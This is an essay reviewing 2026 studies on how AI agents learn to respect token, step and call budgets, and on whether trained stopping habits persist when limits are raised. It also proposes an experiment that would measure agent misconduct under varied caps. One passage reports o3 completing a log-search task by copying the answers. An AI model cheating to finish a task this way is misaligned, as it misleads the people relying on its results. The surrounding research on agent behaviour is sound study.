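The definition applies to whole programs, not single decisions. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier proposed that an agent should maximize expected utility after accounting for the time and effort it spends deliberating. Russell and Subramanian object that working out the best amount of thinking for each decision may itself take a great deal of computation. A program with a crude stopping rule can therefore do better than one that works out when to stop each time.

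Suppose the best program for a slow machine includes the rule "stop after three attempts". On a machine ten times as fast, the program would still stop after three attempts, even though a better program now exists. The slow machine's limit explains why the rule is there, but the rule is part of the program, so the limit and the agent are both responsible for the early stop.

Russell and Subramanian construct "universal" programs that meet a weaker standard of optimality under any time constraint. An agent of that kind would by design use more time under a looser limit.

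Lieder and Griffiths apply the same approach to people, asking which mental strategies make the best use of limited time and computing power. They treat these limits as fixed when deriving a strategy, but note that large enough changes may require a new analysis. Treating the limits as fixed is usually harmless for people because the human brain changes slowly. But operators can multiply an AI agent's budget by 20 at once, as AISI did in its hacking tests, and a strategy that made good use of the old budget may not be a sensible way to use the new one.

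### Training with a penalty for overspending

In their October 2026 study, Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford tried to train agents to make this kind of adjustment. They used the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.5. The agents' main task was to carry out requests in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing short programs. Each agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn. The budget was measured in tokens, steps or calls to the apps, and training covered six budget sizes.

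Lamb and colleagues compared eleven ways of rewarding the agents. One rewarded success alone, and the other ten took the budget into account. The table compares the success-only reward with two of the simplest alternatives.

| Outcome of a run | Success alone | No credit for overspent runs | Penalty for overspent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds over budget | 1 | 0 | −1 |
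| Fails within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails over budget | 0 | 0 | −1 |

An agent rewarded only for success loses nothing by exceeding the budget in its prompt, so it has no reason to stay within it. If a success that exceeds the budget earns no credit, the agent gains nothing by going over, but it does no worse than if it had failed within the budget. If exceeding the budget also carries a penalty, an agent that is about to go over does better to give up.

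The penalty generally produced the agents that most often finished within budget, but it also made them somewhat less successful. Across all the tests, their success rate within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. The gap was 3.3 points when the researchers only withheld credit. Lamb and colleagues suggest the penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit.

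Before this training, the larger model solved 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps and the smaller one solved 19%. Training on success alone helped, but those agents used about the same amount regardless of the budget stated in the prompt. Agents trained with the better budget-based rewards succeeded within budget more often. Under step and token budgets, they generally used more when the stated budget was larger and when the task was harder. They also learned to make more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, up to 1.9 with 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step regardless of the budget.

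The behavior carried over to budget sizes that the agents had not seen in training and, without retraining, to ASTRA, a separate personal-assistant benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents learned something general about budgets, although in ASTRA they also acted by writing short programs, as they had in training. Most of the comparisons rest on a single training run, and the prompts included advice on saving steps, so the effect of the rewards alone is uncertain.

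Training had taught these agents to stay moderate without a cutoff. They learned to match their resource use to a number in the prompt, so an operator who raised that number would usually get more resource use and more solved tasks. Such an agent is disposed to respect budgets, which is different from being disposed to stop when the work is good enough.

Lamb and colleagues also tested a hard cutoff during training, which ended each run at the budget. It did worse than letting runs continue and withholding the credit, by an average of 7.6 points. During this training, an agent can't exceed the budget because the scaffold ends the run, so the researchers point out that its perfect record is no evidence that it has learned to stop.

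Developers of some leading models already use similar rewards. According to Lamb and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a penalty that grows with cost, and Kimi K3 was trained with a fixed penalty for exceeding a limit. Some of the moderation that evaluators see in released models may come from rewards like these.

### Does a training cap leave a lasting habit?

Token limits during training can shape a model's behavior even when nobody intends them to. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. Two earned rewards for correct answers alone, one with a limit of 16,000 tokens and the other with a limit of 8,000. The third also had an 8,000-token limit, but earned a reward only if it answered correctly within the budget requested in the prompt, which could be as low as 1,000 tokens. In the tests, every model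 could write up to 32,768 tokens.

| Training | Correct, 1,000 tokens requested | Correct and within 1,000 tokens | Average length, 1,000 requested | Average length, 8,000 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.7% | 0% | 7,554 | 8,977 |
| Correctness only, 16,000 limit | 78.2% | 3.7% | 5,120 | 5,599 |
| Correctness only, 8,000 limit | 78.6% | 28.4% | 1,892 | 2,413 |
| Correct and within requested budget | 76.5% | 73.3% | 421 | 1,409 |

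The two models trained only for correctness were almost equally accurate, but the one with the tighter training limit wrote little more than a third as much. Its average length was also far below its 8,000-token limit, so the limit had done more than remove the longest answers. Neither model changed its length much when the prompt asked for something shorter. The third model, whose reward depended on the requested length, wrote more than three times as much when the requested budget rose from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

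Training can also have the opposite effect and teach an agent to deliberate too long. In a simpler experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small decision-making program to choose among five depths of deliberation before each task. When deliberation took no time in training, the program chose the slowest setting in 94% of episodes. It kept doing so once deliberation took real time, and missed 79% of its deadlines. A program trained with the real delays used the slowest setting in 21% of episodes and missed no deadlines.

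The most thorough study of the effect is *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, November 2026), which trained small models from three families under fixed token limits and then tested them on competition mathematics with much larger limits. After training with a 4,000-token limit, Qwen3.5-4B solved 34.8 percentage points more problems than the original model when both could write 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points fewer when both could write 64,000. At the higher limit, it wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, while the original model wrote about 27,000. All 18 training runs in the main comparison showed the same reversal.

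The habit of writing less spread beyond mathematics, sometimes to good effect. A copy trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens wrote less than half as much as the original model on graduate-level science questions and less than a quarter as much on coding problems. With 64,000 tokens available, it scored only 2.2 points lower on the science questions and 1.0 points lower on the coding problems. Much of the original's extra writing on those tasks evidently did little to improve its scores.

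Zavidnyi and colleagues then tested whether the model trained at 4,000 tokens was just stopping too soon. They removed its final answer, added the word "Wait" and had it continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens per mathematics problem but solved no more of them. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself. The evidence is incomplete, because even then the model wrote far less than the original model. Still, the result makes asking an agent to continue a less reliable test. An evaluator who saw no improvement would probably conclude that the model had reached the limit of its ability, even though the original model could solve those problems with enough tokens.

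Most of the damage seems to come from giving unfinished answers no reward during training. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen on three sets of problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens. On the easiest set, the model failed to finish 24% of its answers within the limit before training, and training lowered its score at 64,000 tokens by 6.8 points. On the two harder sets, where 79% and 99% of answers were unfinished, the score fell by 22.3 and 24.2 points respectively.

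In another comparison, the model imitated its own correct solutions. Imitating solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens did no harm. When the researchers instead cut longer solutions off at 4,000 tokens and forced an answer, imitating them lowered the model's score at 64,000 tokens by 38.4 points. The cut solutions probably came from harder problems, so the interruption may not explain all of the difference.

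*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) provides separate support. It trained models under various token limits, then tested them all with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The results followed the same trends as when each model was tested with the limit it was trained under.

None of these habits comes from long runs of tool use, and the models that Zavidnyi and colleagues tested have only four to five billion active parameters. Still, agent training often works similarly, since a run that hits its cap usually gets no reward. For this reason, an agent trained only on runs of an hour or two might leave most of a 10-hour limit unused, as agents in PostTrainBench did.

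Varying the limit during training may prevent the habit from forming. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that a reasoning-effort setting could make the cap an explicit input to the model rather than a hidden assumption. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the effort setting determines how much the model may write, and the shorter of two equally correct solutions gets a higher reward. On a software benchmark, this training widened the range of budgets over which performance kept improving. When an operator raises the setting, a model trained this way is likely to look less moderate than one trained with a fixed cap, even if the two started out identical.

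### Is a trained habit the model's own?

One argument for counting a learned stopping habit as the model's own is that the habit is inside the model. Zavidnyi and colleagues describe the training budget, once only a limit on training cost, as having become part of the model's learned behavior. Simon made a related point about living things: some of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism, so a theory of choice has to include the chooser's internal limits. The habit's origin in training hardly disqualifies it, because a model's coding skill and its tendency to refuse harmful requests also come from training. The habit also persisted, as a trait should, when the researchers raised the limit to 16 times its training value, and it appeared on subjects that the training had not covered.

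The opposing view is that an agent's habit of stopping lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Lieder and Griffiths give a theoretical reason, which is that a strategy that makes the best use of one set of resources may no longer do so when the resources change. Studies of training give a practical reason. *When2Think* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models use more tokens than training on worked examples did, and attributes this to rewards that depend only on the right answer and set no explicit limit on length. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) describes models whose answers grow longer during such training even on questions they can already solve. If rewards for hard problems can lengthen the work on easy ones, rewards for persistence could unintentionally erode the habit of stopping.

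Developers can also train models to use fewer tokens. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a reward that cut token use on reasoning tasks by more than 40% without lowering performance. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) made models briefer by having them solve several problems within one shared token budget. It also found that explicit length penalties made training collapse. Lamb and colleagues used such penalties successfully, so the result evidently depends a great deal on how developers apply the pressure.

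Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify who will use the answer. An operator who raises a finished model's budget wants to know what that model will do, and a trained habit is good evidence of that. It is much weaker evidence for someone forecasting next year's models, who needs to know what the next round of training will reward. Operators can therefore reasonably treat the habit as belonging to the model, as long as they don't assume that later models will share it.

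Neither case shows that an agent that tends to stop early is also restrained in other ways. An agent can finish quickly by cheating, as o3 did when it completed Thaman's log search in two calls by copying the answers. The training studies did not measure misconduct, so it is unknown whether an agent that has learned to use less of its budget also cheats less, or whether pressure to finish within budget makes it more likely to take shortcuts.

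### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Lieder and Griffiths note that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behavior, so raising a single cap reveals little about why an agent stays moderate. An experiment that changes several things separately would reveal more. The table shows when an agent should stop under each explanation if it can see the stated budget but not the enforced cap.

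| What governs stopping | Higher enforced cap | Higher stated budget | Lower price per step | More demanding goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enforced cap alone | Later | No change | No change | No change |
| Value weighed against cost | No change | No change | Later | Later if the goal is worth more |
| A fixed standard | No change | No change | No change | Later |
| A habit of length from training | No change | No change | No change | Little change |
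| The stated budget | No change | Later | No change | Little change |

The core of the experiment would test every combination of an enforced cap (1,000 or 10,000 steps) and what the agent is told about its budget (nothing, 1,000 steps or 10,000 steps). An agent should be able to finish the task honestly well within 1,000 steps, so that a shortage of steps can't cause the misconduct. Agents told 10,000 but cut off at 1,000 would be useful only for comparing their first 1,000 steps with those of the other groups.

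Every agent should be able to quit without penalty, using an action that ends the run and a permitted way to report that the task is impossible. The scaffold should never prompt it to continue. The tasks should include some with no natural end, such as making a program run faster, and some with a natural end for comparison.

For misconduct, the experimenters would record each harmful act, each opportunity for one and the step at which it occurred. If the normal rate is one harmful act per 10,000 steps and the larger budget doubles it, each group would need about 230,000 steps, or 230 runs of 1,000 steps, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If an agent typically stops after 60 steps, each group would need more than 3,800 runs. Harmful acts also tend to cluster in particular tasks and runs, which would increase the number of runs needed.

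To find out how much of the moderation comes from training, experimenters would need several copies of one open model. They could train one copy under a short cap, another under a long cap and a third with a penalty for exceeding varied stated budgets, then run the same tests on all three. Lamb and colleagues' experiments already include much of what this would require, such as agents that can end their own runs, stated budgets and tests without a cutoff, but they do not include tasks with no natural end or count misconduct.

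The last step would be to train each copy further on unrelated tasks that reward persistence, then repeat the tests. If a copy still stopped at the same standard, its moderation would be robust enough to matter for later models. If it instead kept working until its budget ran out, the experimenters could check whether its rate of misconduct per step had changed or only the number of steps.
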